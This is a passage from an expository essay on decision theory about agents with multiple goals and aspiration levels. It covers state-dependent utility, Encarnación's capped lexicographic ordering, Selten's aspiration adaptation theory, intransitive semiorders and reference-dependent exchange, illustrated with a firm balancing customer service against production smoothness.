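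| Present bundle | Next bundle | Attended goal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Smoothness | 8 |
| A | B | Smoothness | 12 |
| B | B | Service | 8 |
| B | A | Service | 12 |

These values never change, so v is stable. But no ranking of the bundles alone can replace it. If each bundle had a fixed value, the gains from the two swaps would sum to zero, but in the table both gains are 4. Choices within a state don't fix comparisons across states, so an observer could rescale the values in each state separately, but both gains would stay positive.

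The economists Alistair Munro and Robert Sugden study such swaps using what they call an exchange relation. Taken literally, v describes a firm that values the act of moving. A firm that planned ahead to maximize this value would swap A and B forever and look for someone to trade with. Managers trying to fix their delivery problems are unlikely to want that.

A state that depends on past choices need not lead to such a result. *Fatness and fitness* models an animal that can forage, which brings food and a small risk of predators, or rest, which brings neither. When switching between the two carries no extra risk, the best rule for survival is to forage when reserves are below a single threshold and rest when they are above it. The animal therefore seems to dither, which looks like a firm switching goals around an aspiration level, and its reserves depend on its own past choices.

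The forager's preferences, however, come from a single value for each level of reserves, which is the chance of surviving from that level. It may prefer foraging to resting at one moment and resting to foraging at the next, but it always prefers a level of reserves with a better chance of survival. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function is similar in that each reward is the difference between the values of two positions. No such values exist for the firm that accepts both swaps.

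### A function that fits everything

If the state can include anything, some state-dependent function will fit any behaviour. For example, the state could be the agent's whole history, including its own actions, and the function could assign a utility of 1 to each continuation the agent chooses and 0 to each one it rejects. The agent then maximises utility whatever it does, even if it decides by tossing a coin. This function also fits a firm that swaps A for B on Monday and refuses the same swap on Tuesday, because the firm's history is a day longer on Tuesday and so its state is different. The AI researcher John Wentworth has discussed a related move, which splits one state into several according to how the agent reached it.

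A good fit is therefore no evidence that the agent has such a utility function. The objection also applies to more modest theories. In *Meaningful Theorems*, Blow and Crawford (2023) found that utility functions u(q, r), where q is what a consumer gets and r is a reference point such as a target or an expectation, can fit virtually any data on consumer demand unless two conditions hold. One is that the researcher can observe the reference points or model them precisely. Otherwise, the researcher can assume a different target, and so a different ranking of the options, for each day, and a single day's choice can't reveal an inconsistency.

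The other condition, constant sensitivity, limits how preferences vary with the reference point. If a cabdriver has one target for earnings and another for hours, the possible days fall into four regions, depending on whether earnings and hours are above or below their targets. The driver's ranking of days may differ between regions, but within a region it must stay the same wherever the targets lie.

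Blow and Crawford applied this to New York cabdrivers, who in earlier data tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Colin Camerer and colleagues had proposed in 1997 that drivers aim for a daily income and are much more sensitive to falling short of it than to exceeding it. Henry Farber later estimated the targets from the drivers' behaviour. His model fitted better than the standard one, but the estimates were unstable. Blow and Crawford instead based targets for earnings and hours on what a driver could reasonably expect. They compared the models driver by driver and penalised each model for how easily it could fit random data. For many drivers, the model with targets fitted better than the standard one even after this penalty.

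### Predictions that could fail

State-dependent utility can be tested when the observer names a few measurable states before seeing the choices. It then predicts that an agent facing the same options in the same state will rank them the same way, apart from random error, and that a reversal will disappear once an experimenter makes the states equal. Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested the second prediction by equalising the starlings' intake. A cycle of strict preferences within a single named state would refute the view for that choice of states.

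*Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports tests of monkeys' food choices at several levels of hunger. One monkey, Ada, showed several cycles of this kind when she was full. She seems to have faced each pair of foods only twice, however, so a few careless choices could have produced the cycles. A full monkey has little reason to choose carefully, which fits the explanation that mistakes do less harm when reserves are high.

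The evidence from roundworms is harder to explain with state-dependent utility. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports three odours, at particular doses, for which worms significantly preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Differences between individual worms did not account for this cycle, which the researchers traced to effects within single sensory neurons. An observer could still treat exposure to each pair of odours as a different state, but then each new set of options would add another state, and the theory would predict very little.

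Consistent choices between pairs of options don't establish a utility function either. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* points out that tests of such choices usually ignore amounts, so they can't show whether an animal prefers more food to less. The paper uses a stricter test, which varies the amounts and checks for contradictions across whole chains of choices. The worms' food choices were consistent with maximising utility, although the same species' choices between odours can form a cycle.

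For the firm with two goals, an observer could name four states in advance: both goals met, only service below target, only smoothness below target, and both below target. The observer might then predict that a firm with only smoothness below target accepts any offer that raises smoothness. The prediction would fail if the firm agreed to exchange A for B one month and refused the same exchange the next, with the same levels and targets.

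If a firm finishes whatever it has started, the observer needs to add the attended goal to the list of states. At C 9 and S 9, such a firm will work on service if service was already its attended goal and on smoothness otherwise. The observer can identify the attended goal from budgets or meeting agendas. But if the observer infers it from the choice it is supposed to explain, no choice could count against the theory.

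## Third view: the goals are ranked, so a lexicographic ordering fits

A firm might always put customer service before smooth production, even when smoothness is further below its aspiration level. The simplest such ranking is a lexicographic ordering, which compares outcomes on service first and uses smoothness only to break exact ties. But a firm with this ordering would hardly ever switch goals, because it would go on improving service whether the score was 12 points, 20 or 100.

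In a short paper of 1964, the Filipino economist José Encarnación solved this problem by adding satisfactory levels like Simon's to the ordering.

### Capped goals in a fixed order

Encarnación's ordering ignores whatever a goal has above its aspiration level. In the earlier notation, the capped level of goal i is

vᵢ(x) = min(xᵢ, kᵢ).

The agent lists its goals in order of priority and compares the capped levels one after another. The first difference decides:

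x ≻ y if and only if, for some goal j, vⱼ(x) > vⱼ(y), and vᵢ(x) = vᵢ(y) for every goal i ranked above j.

If all the capped levels are equal, the agent is indifferent.

This ordering is complete, because two lists of numbers are either identical or have a first place where they differ, and the list with the larger number there ranks higher. It is also transitive. Suppose x ranks above y and y ranks above z. On the highest-ranked goal where the three are not all equal, x is at least as high as y, and y is at least as high as z. Since they are not all equal, x is strictly higher than z on that goal, so x ranks above z.

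The agent changes goals because of the cap. Suppose service comes first. At C 9 and S 5, the firm works on service, although smoothness has the larger shortfall. Once service reaches 10, further points of service add no value, so the firm chooses by smoothness. If a supplier then fails and service drops to 9, the firm goes back to service. It has switched goals twice without changing its priorities. Unlike a firm that follows the worst-shortfall function, it would behave the same way if it measured smoothness in half-points, because it never compares points of one goal with points of the other.

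The two bundles have these capped levels:

| | Capped service | Capped smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle A (C 12, S 8) | 10 | 8 |
| Bundle B (C 8, S 12) | 8 | 10 |

If service ranks first, A is better, so a firm that holds B will pay to exchange it for A. The firm then attends to smoothness, the only goal still below its aspiration level, but it refuses to take B back because service would fall to 8. A trader can therefore collect only one fee. That fee could be large, since the firm would accept A even if the trader kept all 8 points of smoothness. If smoothness ranks first, the firm would move from A to B once and stay there.

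### Wants, targets and executives

The idea that people rank their wants is older than Encarnación's paper. Georgescu-Roegen (1954), in *Choice, Expectations and Measurability*, contrasted wants with utility and used a hierarchy of wants like the one Carl Menger described in the nineteenth century. In such a hierarchy, extra bread can't make up for a lack of water, whereas a single utility function would require all wants to reduce to a common measure. Fontini (2005), in *Probability and Uncertainty*, credits Georgescu-Roegen with being among the first to see that an agent may be able to compare any two options even though no assignment of real numbers reproduces its ranking. According to Stahn (2006), in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen*, Georgescu-Roegen's attack on utility theory relied heavily on lexicographic ordering, but he never completed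 it.

Planners use the same kind of ranking in goal programming, a method for getting as close as possible to several targets. In the version with priorities, the planner first minimises the shortfall in the top goal, then minimises the shortfall in the second goal among the plans that achieve this, and so on. A goal's capped level is its aspiration level minus its shortfall, so minimising the shortfall maximises the capped level. A planner who penalises only shortfalls therefore follows Encarnación's ordering.

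William Baumol, who taught Encarnación at Princeton, proposed in the late 1950s that firms maximise revenue once profit has reached a sufficient level. Moldau (2002), in *A Theory of the Firm Allowing for Multiple Objectives*, treats this as a ranking in which profit comes first until it reaches that level, and then revenue does. If no plan reaches the level, a firm with ranked goals makes as much profit as it can, whereas treating the level as a constraint would rule out every plan.

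Fabella and de Dios (2001), in *Jose Encarnación*, apply the ordering to badly paid academics, who do the minimum teaching and research their university requires and then earn as much as possible outside it. Van Fleet defines satisficing as reaching a satisfactory level on higher-ranking objectives before turning to lower-ranking ones.

A whole organisation can have such an ordering even if none of its members does. Knoblauch (2003), in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences*, imagines a team of executives choosing between pairs of options. The top executive decides unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes the choice to her second in command, who does the same. Each executive has an ordinary utility function, but the team may have none. Satisfactory levels make this more realistic, because they make indifference common. If two plans would both keep customers happy, the head of sales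 can leave the choice to the head of production.

### Why there may be no utility function

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a lexicographic ordering over continuous quantities has no utility function. His result also applies to Encarnación's ordering if service can take any value between 0 and 10.

Suppose there were a utility function u. At each service level s below 10, the firm prefers smoothness of 6 to smoothness of 5, so u(s, 6) is larger than u(s, 5), and there is a gap between the two numbers. At a higher service level t, both outcomes are better than either outcome at s, so the gap for t lies entirely above the gap for s. The gaps therefore never overlap, and each contains at least one fraction, so every service level would have a different fraction. This is impossible because a numbered list can include every fraction but not every point between 0 and 10, so u can't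 exist.

The argument works even if the second goal has only two levels, as Knoblauch also shows, because the difficulty comes from the infinitely fine scale of the first goal.

A complete and transitive ordering has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set of outcomes that contains, for every pair x ≻ y, an outcome q with x ≽ q ≽ y. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises a finance textbook by Eugene Fama and Merton Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function.

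Debreu's argument needs smoothness to break ties even while service is below 10. A firm that took no notice of smoothness until service was satisfactory would have a utility function after all:

u(C, S) = C if C is below 10, and 10 + min(S, 10) if C is 10 or more.

Under this function A scores 18 and B scores 8. The score jumps when service reaches 10, but a utility function can have jumps. An agent can therefore attend strictly to one goal at a time and still have a stable utility function, unless it breaks ties below the aspiration level.

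Moldau makes the broader claim that satisficing can never be the maximisation of a utility function. Moldau argues, plausibly, that a manager who settles for a satisfactory profit when a higher one is available must also have another goal, such as saving effort. Moldau then infers that no utility function exists because the preference is not continuous, but the function above represents a discontinuous preference. A manager who traded profit against effort at a steady rate would also stop before reaching the highest profit, and would have an ordinary utility function. Moldau counts that manager as having only one goal, so the claim holds at most for goals that the agent refuses to trade off.

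### Large weights on a finite scale

Firms don't measure customer service to infinitely many decimal places. If both goals come in whole points, a large enough weight on service restores a utility function:

u(C, S) = w · min(C, 10) + min(S, 10).

Capped smoothness can vary by at most 10 points, so a single point of service always outweighs it if w is more than 10. With w = 11, A scores 118 and B scores 98.

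Kohli and Jedidi (2007) prove the general condition in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*. For each goal, the smallest step multiplied by the goal's weight must exceed the combined weighted ranges of all lower-ranked goals. Clock time meets this condition if an hour counts for 3,600, a minute for 60 and a second for 1, because one extra hour then outweighs 59 minutes and 59 seconds, which add up to 3,599.

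The required weight grows as the scale gets finer. If the firm measures service in tenths of a point, w has to exceed 100, and if it uses hundredths, 1,000. No finite weight is large enough for every scale, so the method fails for continuous quantities.

The weights are also a poor measure of how much the firm cares about each goal. With whole points, weights of 11 and 1,000 rank outcomes the same way, and Kohli and Jedidi warn researchers against reading such weights as the value of an attribute. The two weights lead to different choices only when the firm faces risk. Suppose it can keep service at 10 and smoothness at 8, or take a gamble that raises smoothness to 10 but may lower service to 9. A firm that maximises expected utility with w = 11 accepts the gamble if the chance of losing the service point is below about 18%. With w = 1,000, it accepts only if the chance is below 0.2%.

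### Risk and the continuity axiom

A firm that gives service strict priority refuses this gamble however small the risk. If the chance of losing the point is q, expected service is 10 − q, which is below 10 for any q above zero. The firm therefore violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, also called the Archimedean axiom. Part of this axiom is that if x ≻ y ≻ z, the agent prefers a gamble between x and z to y for certain when the chance of z is small enough.

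An agent can violate continuity and still have preferences over gambles that are complete, transitive and independent. Independence means that if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it still does so after mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportions. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that such an agent has a list of utilities for each outcome instead of a single one. The agent averages each entry in the list, weighted by probability, and compares the averages lexicographically, which is called lexicographic expected utility. Its preferences never form a cycle, and a trader has much less to gain from a failure of continuity than from a cycle.

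Under risk, however, strict priority makes smoothness almost irrelevant. Almost any production decision slightly changes the chance of a late delivery, so options almost never tie exactly on expected service.

Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, avoids this by capping a probability. For a poor farmer, some level of income is critical, because a family that falls below it might have to sell its water buffalo and could then no longer prepare its land. The risk of a farming technique is the probability that income falls below that level, and the farmer regards some risk α as acceptable. The first thing the farmer compares is

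safety = 1 − max(α, risk),

and the second is expected profit. If α is 5%, techniques with risks of 1% and 4% are equally safe, so the farmer takes the more profitable one. If every technique is riskier than 5%, the farmer takes the least risky. Roumasset applied the model to rice growing in the Philippines and rejected the common view that fear of loss had kept farmers from using fertiliser.

Roumasset's ranking is complete and transitive, but the cap on risk makes it violate independence. Suppose one technique has no risk and another has a 4% risk and a higher profit. The farmer prefers the second. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the farmer can use the chosen technique or must use a third one with a 10% risk. The overall risks are 5% with the first technique and 7% with the second, so the farmer now prefers the first. Hausner's agent would not change its mind, since it averages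 utilities without capping the result.

### Does anyone keep one order of priority?

The main objection is that real agents don't seem to keep their goals in one order. A firm that ranks service first can return to service whenever something outside its control lowers it, but it would never knowingly let service fall below 10 to improve smoothness. If managers sacrifice smoothness for service in one quarter and service for smoothness in the next, with the same aspiration levels, no fixed ranking of the two goals fits their behavior. Fabella and de Dios, who admired Encarnación, concede that lexicographic preferences never gained a significant following, although that is weak evidence about how firms behave.

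Moldau shares some of this doubt. In Encarnación's ordering, a goal keeps its rank until the agent has fully satisfied it, then loses it all at once. Moldau lets each goal's importance vary gradually with how well the agent has satisfied it, so any goal can come first and two can share first place. The agent compares outcomes by the most important goal in each, then by the second most important, and so on. If a firm measures importance by shortfall, this is the worst-shortfall rule with Ogryczak's tie-breaks, and A and B are tied. Moldau's ordering is more flexible, but the firm again has to compare its goals on a common scale, which Encarnación's ordering doesn't require.

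Another reply keeps the order fixed but ranks levels of goals instead of whole goals. Kohli and Jedidi describe a buyer of notebook computers who put Dell machines above all others, then looked at price, and then preferred Compaq to an unbranded machine at the same price, so brand came both before and after price. A firm could similarly rank four aims, with service of 5 first, then smoothness of 5, service of 10 and smoothness of 10. Starting from C 3 and S 3, it would alternate between service and smoothness without changing its ranking. It would still choose A over B, because both bundles achieve the first two aims but only A achieves the third.

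Encarnación later used a similar device in *Preference paradoxes and lexicographic choice* (1987), where the agent compares gambles by expected value, then by the possibility of a large loss, then by the possibility of the highest gain, and finally by expected value again. Only a significant difference counts at each stage. This model is close to the lexicographic semiorders in Manzini and Mariotti's *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (2012). In a lexicographic semiorder, a criterion decides only if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, and the resulting preferences can be cyclic.

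Kohli and Jedidi found that about two-thirds of the people in their study of computer preferences used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard kind. This supports the more flexible orderings over strict priority between whole attributes. It doesn't answer the objection about time, because a buyer's ratings of hypothetical computers can't show whether a firm's managers keep the same priorities from one quarter to the next.

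People's purchases may not reveal whether they rank their goals, either. Encarnación (1981), in *The Lexicographic Consumer Theory*, showed that under certain conditions some familiar results about consumer demand have counterparts for lexicographic preferences, including the Slutsky equation, which separates the effect of a price change into a change in relative prices and a change in purchasing power. In Moldau's version, too, the same demand function can be consistent with either an ordinary utility function or a set of ranked goals.

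Like state-dependent utility, this view is too easy to satisfy if the observer can choose the criteria afterwards. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that lists of utilities, compared lexicographically, can represent any complete and transitive ordering, although the lists may have to be infinitely long. If the observer instead names the goals, their aspiration levels and their order in advance, a single deliberate swap of A for B would count against a ranking that puts service first. Chipman's lists can't represent the preferences of the firm that pays to swap A for B and then pays again to swap back.

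## Fourth view: no fixed preference ordering fits

In *Satisficing* (1975), Radner thought it was often bad psychology to assume that an agent settles conflicts between its goals with a single transitive ordering. The agent may instead settle them over time by switching its attention and effort, "with results that do not appear to be transitive". It can also drop goals and add others.

Radner compared an agent with conflicting goals to a group of people with conflicting interests. A group can lack a preference ordering even when every member has one. Suppose the heads of sales, production and finance vote on three plans. Sales ranks them 1, 2, 3, production ranks them 2, 3, 1, and finance ranks them 3, 1, 2. A majority then prefers plan 1 to plan 2, plan 2 to plan 3, and plan 3 to plan 1.

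The team of executives in Knoblauch's example avoids this because the same person always decides first. But suppose the head of production decides whenever smoothness is below its aspiration level, and the head of sales decides whenever service is below its own. The firm will exchange bundle A (C 12, S 8) for bundle B (C 8, S 12) and then exchange B back for A, even though each head has a consistent ranking.

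### Selten's grid

Radner made the remark in passing. The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten had already published a theory of agents without a utility function in 1962. In *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996), Selten describes the theory as a general model of non-optimising behaviour.

The agent in this theory has several goals, such as profit and market share, but no rate of exchange between them. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, say this may be because the problem is too complex for anyone to work out a rate or because the agent lacks the resources to calculate one. In their example, a company wants to maximize profit but guides its decisions by sales, brand awareness and investment in production.

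Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, explains the procedure with two goals:

1. The agent marks off a scale of possible aspiration levels for each goal. The two scales form a grid, and each point on the grid is a pair of aspiration levels.
2. The agent starts at one point, perhaps the one it reached in the last period, and finds out whether it is feasible. It doesn't know in advance which points are feasible, but it can ask about any particular point, as top managers ask their departments whether they can meet a set of targets.
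3. If the point is feasible, the agent tries to raise one aspiration level by one step. Every point has an urgency order, which determines the goal the agent tries to raise first. If that step isn't feasible, the agent tries the next goal in the order.
4. If the point isn't feasible, the agent lowers one aspiration level by one step. The goal it lowers is the retreat variable for that point. The agent goes on retreating until it reaches a feasible point, and then tries to move up again.
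5. When no upward step is feasible, the agent stops and carries out the plan that belongs to the point.

Because the urgency order can differ from point to point, the agent may raise one goal for a while and then turn to the other. Rosenfeld and Kraus call the urgency orders and retreat variables local procedural preferences. These preferences determine the agent's next step from its current point, but they don't rank distant points.

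### One procedure, three stopping points

Suppose the firm's scales for service and smoothness go up in steps of 2, and a pair of levels is feasible if their sum is 20 or less. Raising service is more urgent while service is below 10, and raising smoothness is more urgent otherwise. The stopping point then depends on where the firm starts.

| Start | Next steps | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| C 8, S 8 | C rises to 10, then S rises to 10 | C 10, S 10 |
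| C 12, S 4 | S rises to 6, then to 8 | C 12, S 8 (bundle A) |
| C 4, S 12 | C rises to 6, then to 8 | C 8, S 12 (bundle B) |

The options and the urgency orders are the same in every row. Selten points out that an agent with a utility function would have to compare the stopping point with other points on the frontier. This agent does not make that comparison.

A temporary setback can also have a lasting effect. Suppose the firm is at A when a supplier fails, and for a while the two levels can add up to no more than 16. The retreat variable is service while its level is above 10, and smoothness otherwise. The firm lowers service from 12 to 10, which isn't enough, so it also lowers smoothness from 8 to 6. When the supplier recovers, the firm raises smoothness to 10 and stops at C 10 and S 10. It has the same options as before the failure, but it doesn't return to A.

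A firm with a utility function could behave like this if it were indifferent between the three stopping points. To test that explanation, suppose C 12 and S 10, a small improvement on A, also becomes feasible. A firm that starts at C 12 and S 4 now goes past A and stops at the new point, while a firm that starts at C 4 and S 12 still stops at B. If stopping points revealed preferences, B would be at least as good as the new point and therefore strictly better than A. But in the original case, the firm could stop at A when B was available. No complete and transitive ordering fits both results.

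An incomplete ordering does fit if it ranks one outcome above another only when the first is higher on at least one goal and lower on none. This ordering leaves A and B unranked. It has no cycles, because each upward step raises one goal without lowering the other. Selten's agent therefore has no complete ordering, but its preferences are not circular, and the theory contains no rule for whether the agent would swap A for B.

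Even the lack of a complete ordering is hard to infer from where the firm stops. The firm at B may not know that C 12 and S 10 is feasible, since it checks only neighbouring points. A firm that wanted the highest total of C and S but searched the same way could also stop at B, with a total of 20, and miss the 22 available elsewhere. To tell the two firms apart, someone would have to offer each firm a choice between the two outcomes.

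Selten also argues more generally against utility functions. He says that checking a large body of judgements for consistency is an NP-complete problem, which roughly means that the work grows too fast for people to do it. But an agent, such as a manager who judges every offer by its worst shortfall, can be consistent without checking.

The goals in Selten's theory are also often means to something else. In laboratory experiments that broadly supported the theory, Selten and colleagues paid participants according to their total profit. The participants could rank final results by profit, but they didn't know how much current profit to give up for better quality or brand awareness. Rosenfeld and Kraus report that Selten offered the theory only as "a useful point of departure" and expected experiments to lead to changes in it.

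### When small differences add up

Other procedures can compare any two options and still produce no ordering. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience. Because IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, the employer treats two candidates as equally intelligent unless their scores differ by more than 3 points. If the candidates are treated as equally intelligent, the employer chooses the more experienced one. This rule is a lexicographic semiorder.

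Suppose the firm puts service first in the same way, but ignores service gaps under 2 points and chooses by smoothness in those cases. It compares bundle B with two new bundles, D and E.

| | Service (C) | Smoothness (S) | Is service at least 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle B | 8 | 12 | No |
| Bundle D | 9 | 10 | No |
| Bundle E | 10 | 8 | Yes |

B and D differ by only 1 point of service, so the firm chooses B for its smoothness. D and E also differ by 1 point, so it chooses D. But B and E differ by 2 points, which is enough for the firm to choose based on service, so it chooses E. It prefers B to D, D to E, and E to B.

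A firm could enter this cycle without noticing. Starting from E, its managers twice accept a slightly worse service record in exchange for a smoother schedule, and each loss looks negligible. When they compare the result with E, the total loss in service is large enough to matter to them, and they want to go back.

Tversky thought the rule especially appealing when information is unreliable, but an employer with unreliable scores could instead treat a 2-point gap in IQ as weak evidence and give it a small weight. Adding the weighted IQ score to a score for experience would produce a transitive ranking. The cycle comes from treating a small difference as no difference, which saves effort. Several of the students in Tversky's experiments made intransitive choices, although Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences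 is still lacking.

### Thresholds on levels

Aspiration levels are also thresholds, but a utility function can represent a ranking that uses one. Suppose the firm first checks whether service is at least 10 and then chooses by smoothness. E passes the check and B and D fail, so the firm prefers E to both. It prefers B to D because B scores higher on smoothness. Adding 100 points for passing to the smoothness score gives utilities of 108 for E, 12 for B and 10 for D, which match this ranking.

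Whether a bundle reaches 10 depends only on that bundle, so if B and D are on the same side of the threshold, and D and E are too, then B and E must also be on the same side. The same doesn't hold for gaps under 2, because a gap is between two bundles, and two gaps under 2 can add up to a gap of 2 or more.

Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, prove that an agent who narrows down its options using a checklist of properties in a fixed order acts as if it were maximising a utility function, provided it reaches every decision after finitely many checks. For example, someone buying a used car might first eliminate cars above a maximum price, then those without a manual transmission, then those that aren't sports cars. If none of the remaining cars has the next property, the buyer skips that property.

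If the checklist is finite, weights like those used for ranked goals on a finite scale give such a function. For three properties, the weights could be 4, 2 and 1. Twenty properties are enough to distinguish more than a million grades of outcome.

A small change to the checklist can bring cycles back. In their paper on lexicographic semiorders, Manzini and Mariotti let an option be good, neutral or bad on each criterion. Good beats bad, but neutral ties with both. The example below adapts one of theirs to a buyer who looks at location, then size, then price.

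| | Location | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| House X | Neutral | Good | Bad |
| House Y | Good | Bad | Good |
| House Z | Bad | Neutral | Good |

The buyer chooses X over Y on size, Y over Z on location, and Z over X on price. If a good rating also beat a neutral one, and a neutral rating beat a bad one, location alone would rank the houses Y, X, Z, and the choices would not form a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti show that, with enough three-valued criteria, this method can reproduce any pattern of choices between pairs, so a good fit is again weak evidence.

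Level thresholds prevent cycles only if the agent's priorities stay fixed. The firm that traded A for B and back again had fixed aspiration levels, but its priority changed with the bundle it held.

### Choosing from a shortlist

An agent can also choose in a circle when its most important criterion applies only to some pairs. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) gives the example of a driver with three routes to work of different lengths. The driver compares them by traffic first and then by length. The long route has less traffic than the short one, but the driver can't easily compare the traffic on other pairs.

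Between the long and short routes, the driver takes the long one because it has less traffic. In the other two pairs, traffic doesn't affect the choice, so the driver picks the shorter route, taking the short route over the middle one and the middle route over the long one. These choices form a cycle, but the driver can still choose when all three routes are open. The driver rules out the short route because of its traffic, then takes the middle route because it is shorter than the long one.

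Manzini and Mariotti call this a rational shortlist method. One criterion narrows the options to a shortlist, and a second picks one from it. Both criteria and their order stay the same for every set of options. The method can be principled. For example, an arbitrator might first reject any settlement that is worse for someone and better for nobody than an available alternative, and then choose the fairest of the rest. This procedure can also produce cycles.

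The usual test for a utility function is the weak axiom of revealed preference. In this setting, an agent that ever chooses x when y is available must never choose y when x is available. The driver breaks this rule by taking the middle route when all three are open but the short route when the long one is closed. Manzini and Mariotti prove that an agent's choices fit a rational shortlist method exactly when they satisfy two weaker conditions:

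- Expansion: if the agent chooses an option from each of two sets, it also chooses that option from the two sets combined.
- Weak WARP: if the agent chooses x over y when they are the only options, and also chooses x from a larger set containing y, it doesn't choose y from any set in between that contains both.

Suppose a diner chooses steak over fish, and still chooses steak when a large selection of pizzas is added to the menu. Under Weak WARP, the diner must not choose fish when the menu has steak, fish and only a few of those pizzas, because if the full selection gives no reason to switch to fish, part of it shouldn't either.

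Expansion rules out a different pattern, in which the driver takes the long route whenever only one other route is open but takes another route when all three are open. No shortlist can explain this. If the long route beats each rival separately, neither rival can eliminate it on traffic or on length, so it must also win when all three are open. Adding more criteria, such as scenery, doesn't help. The theory therefore allows cycles between pairs but can still be falsified.

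The theory also doesn't fit the firm that swaps A and B. A shortlist method always picks the same option from a given set, but this firm's choice depends on which bundle it holds.

### Search without preference

People who study limited rationality can reply that a search rule need not reveal any preference. Radner's rule of putting out fires only allocates the manager's effort to whichever activity is doing worst. If several are tied for worst, the manager stays with the current activity if it is one of them, and otherwise takes the first on a fixed list. The rule does not determine whether the manager would trade A for B.

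Radner also gave a reason why search rules may not be optimal. An agent could try to improve its method of search, and then its method of improving that method, but eventually it has to stop and use a rule that it hasn't optimised. Manzini and Mariotti make a related point about choice, writing that with bounded rationality "it may be inappropriate to even consider maximization".

An agent that stops at a target may still be maximising. Radner describes someone who looks for the largest value in a series of random draws, knows the odds, and loses a fixed amount with each draw. The best policy is to stop at the first value that reaches a certain level, so a perfect maximiser behaves like a satisficer. In other simple search problems, the best policy uses no aspiration level. An observer who sees only that an agent stops at a target can't tell whether it has worked out the best policy or is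 following a habit.

This reply answers the charge that goal switching is inconsistent, but it also weakens the case that no ordering fits. If switching shows only where the agent directs its effort, it can't show that the agent lacks a stable utility function. A manager who paid to swap A for B and later paid to swap back would be stronger evidence. Both bundles are known and available, so an unfinished search couldn't explain the payments.

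## What happens to the goals the agent is not attending to

An offer to a manager who is working on smoothness will usually affect customer service too. The manager can ignore that effect, refuse any offer that takes service below its aspiration level, or compare the two shortfalls. The four views differ mainly on how the manager treats this effect. All of these managers might work on the production schedule while the firm holds bundle A (C 12, S 8), so an observer can tell them apart only by the offers they accept.

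### Which exchanges the agent accepts

Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, describe consumers whose preferences depend on a reference point, such as the bundle they own. Their exchange relation compares a bundle x with the bundle y that the agent holds:

- x R y means that the agent, holding y and judging from y, is willing to exchange it for x.
- x P y means that the agent, in the same position, strictly prefers x.

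An agent with a single complete preference would accept at least one of the two swaps between A and B. The goal-switching agent may refuse both, because it judges each swap from a different position. It also doesn't consider how a new bundle will change its preferences.

Under weak acyclicity, Munro and Sugden's condition against cycles, an agent that is willing to move from x to y through one or more exchanges must not strictly prefer x once it holds y. They expect consumers to meet this condition because every step of a cycle requires giving something up, which people are reluctant to do. Owning a bundle tends to make a consumer value it more, but goal switching may have the opposite effect on a firm, because the firm attends to whichever goal the bundle leaves below its aspiration.

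The condition guarantees a kind of utility function. Suppose there are finitely many bundles, and let u(x) be the number of bundles, including x itself, from which the agent could reach x through exchanges it accepts. If x R y, every bundle that leads to y also leads to x, so u(x) is at least as large as u(y). If x P y, then u(x) is strictly larger, because x counts towards u(x) but, by the condition, can't lead to y. Conversely, if some score never falls when the agent accepts an exchange, and rises whenever the agent strictly prefers the new bundle, the agent can't complete a cycle that includes a strict preference. So we can show that a switching rule has no cycles by finding a score that rises with every exchange the rule accepts.

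Such a score is weaker than a stable utility function, because the agent may refuse swaps that would raise the score. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, give the example of an agent that keeps whichever of x and y it already holds. Its choices never cycle, but its ranking of x and y depends on which one it holds. For agents without cycles, they prove that the final choice is independent of the starting point if and only if an agent that strictly prefers x to y while holding x also does so while holding y.

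When quantities are continuous, an agent may refuse a large change but accept it in small steps. In one version of an example from Munro and Sugden, an agent that holds (r₁, r₂) prefers bundles (x₁, x₂) with a lower value of

r₁^1.5 / x₁ + r₂^1.5 / x₂.

An agent that holds A values A at 6.29. It refuses C 10 and S 10, valued at 6.42, but accepts C 11.5 and S 8.5, valued at 6.28. Once it holds that bundle, it accepts C 11 and S 9, and then moves in further small steps towards C 10 and S 10. Each step raises √C + √S, so the agent has a stable long-run ranking, even though it refused a bundle that this ranking places above A. Munro and Sugden's condition guarantees a long-run ranking whenever the agent's indifference curves are smooth.

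They also prove that an agent that keeps taking worthwhile opportunities to trade will approach bundles it doesn't want to leave. But they assume that a small change in what the agent holds makes only a small change in its preferences. A firm whose service drops from 10 to 9.9 may switch from judging offers by smoothness to judging them by service. The proof therefore doesn't cover goal switching, and each switching rule needs its own check for cycles.

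### Judging by the attended goal alone

A firm that ignores its other goals fails the condition even when there are only two bundles. As in the original example, it strictly prefers B (C 8, S 12) when it holds A and A when it holds B, so no single ranking of the bundles fits both preferences.

Apesteguia and Ballester use the same switching back and forth as their first example of a cycle. They show that an agent can be consistent from every reference point and still behave this way.

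Nothing stops the unattended goal from collapsing, either. From A, the firm would accept C 0 and S 9, because smoothness is one point higher. Service would then have the larger shortfall, so the firm would accept C 1 and S 0. Each swap is an improvement by the firm's own standard at the time, but together they leave both goals far below where they began.

### Fixed priorities with floors

Suppose instead that the firm ranks its goals and always attends to the highest-ranked goal that is below its aspiration level. Call that goal a. All the goals ranked above a are satisfied, and the firm uses their aspiration levels as floors. Holding y, it accepts x if

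xₐ > yₐ, and xᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every goal i ranked above a.
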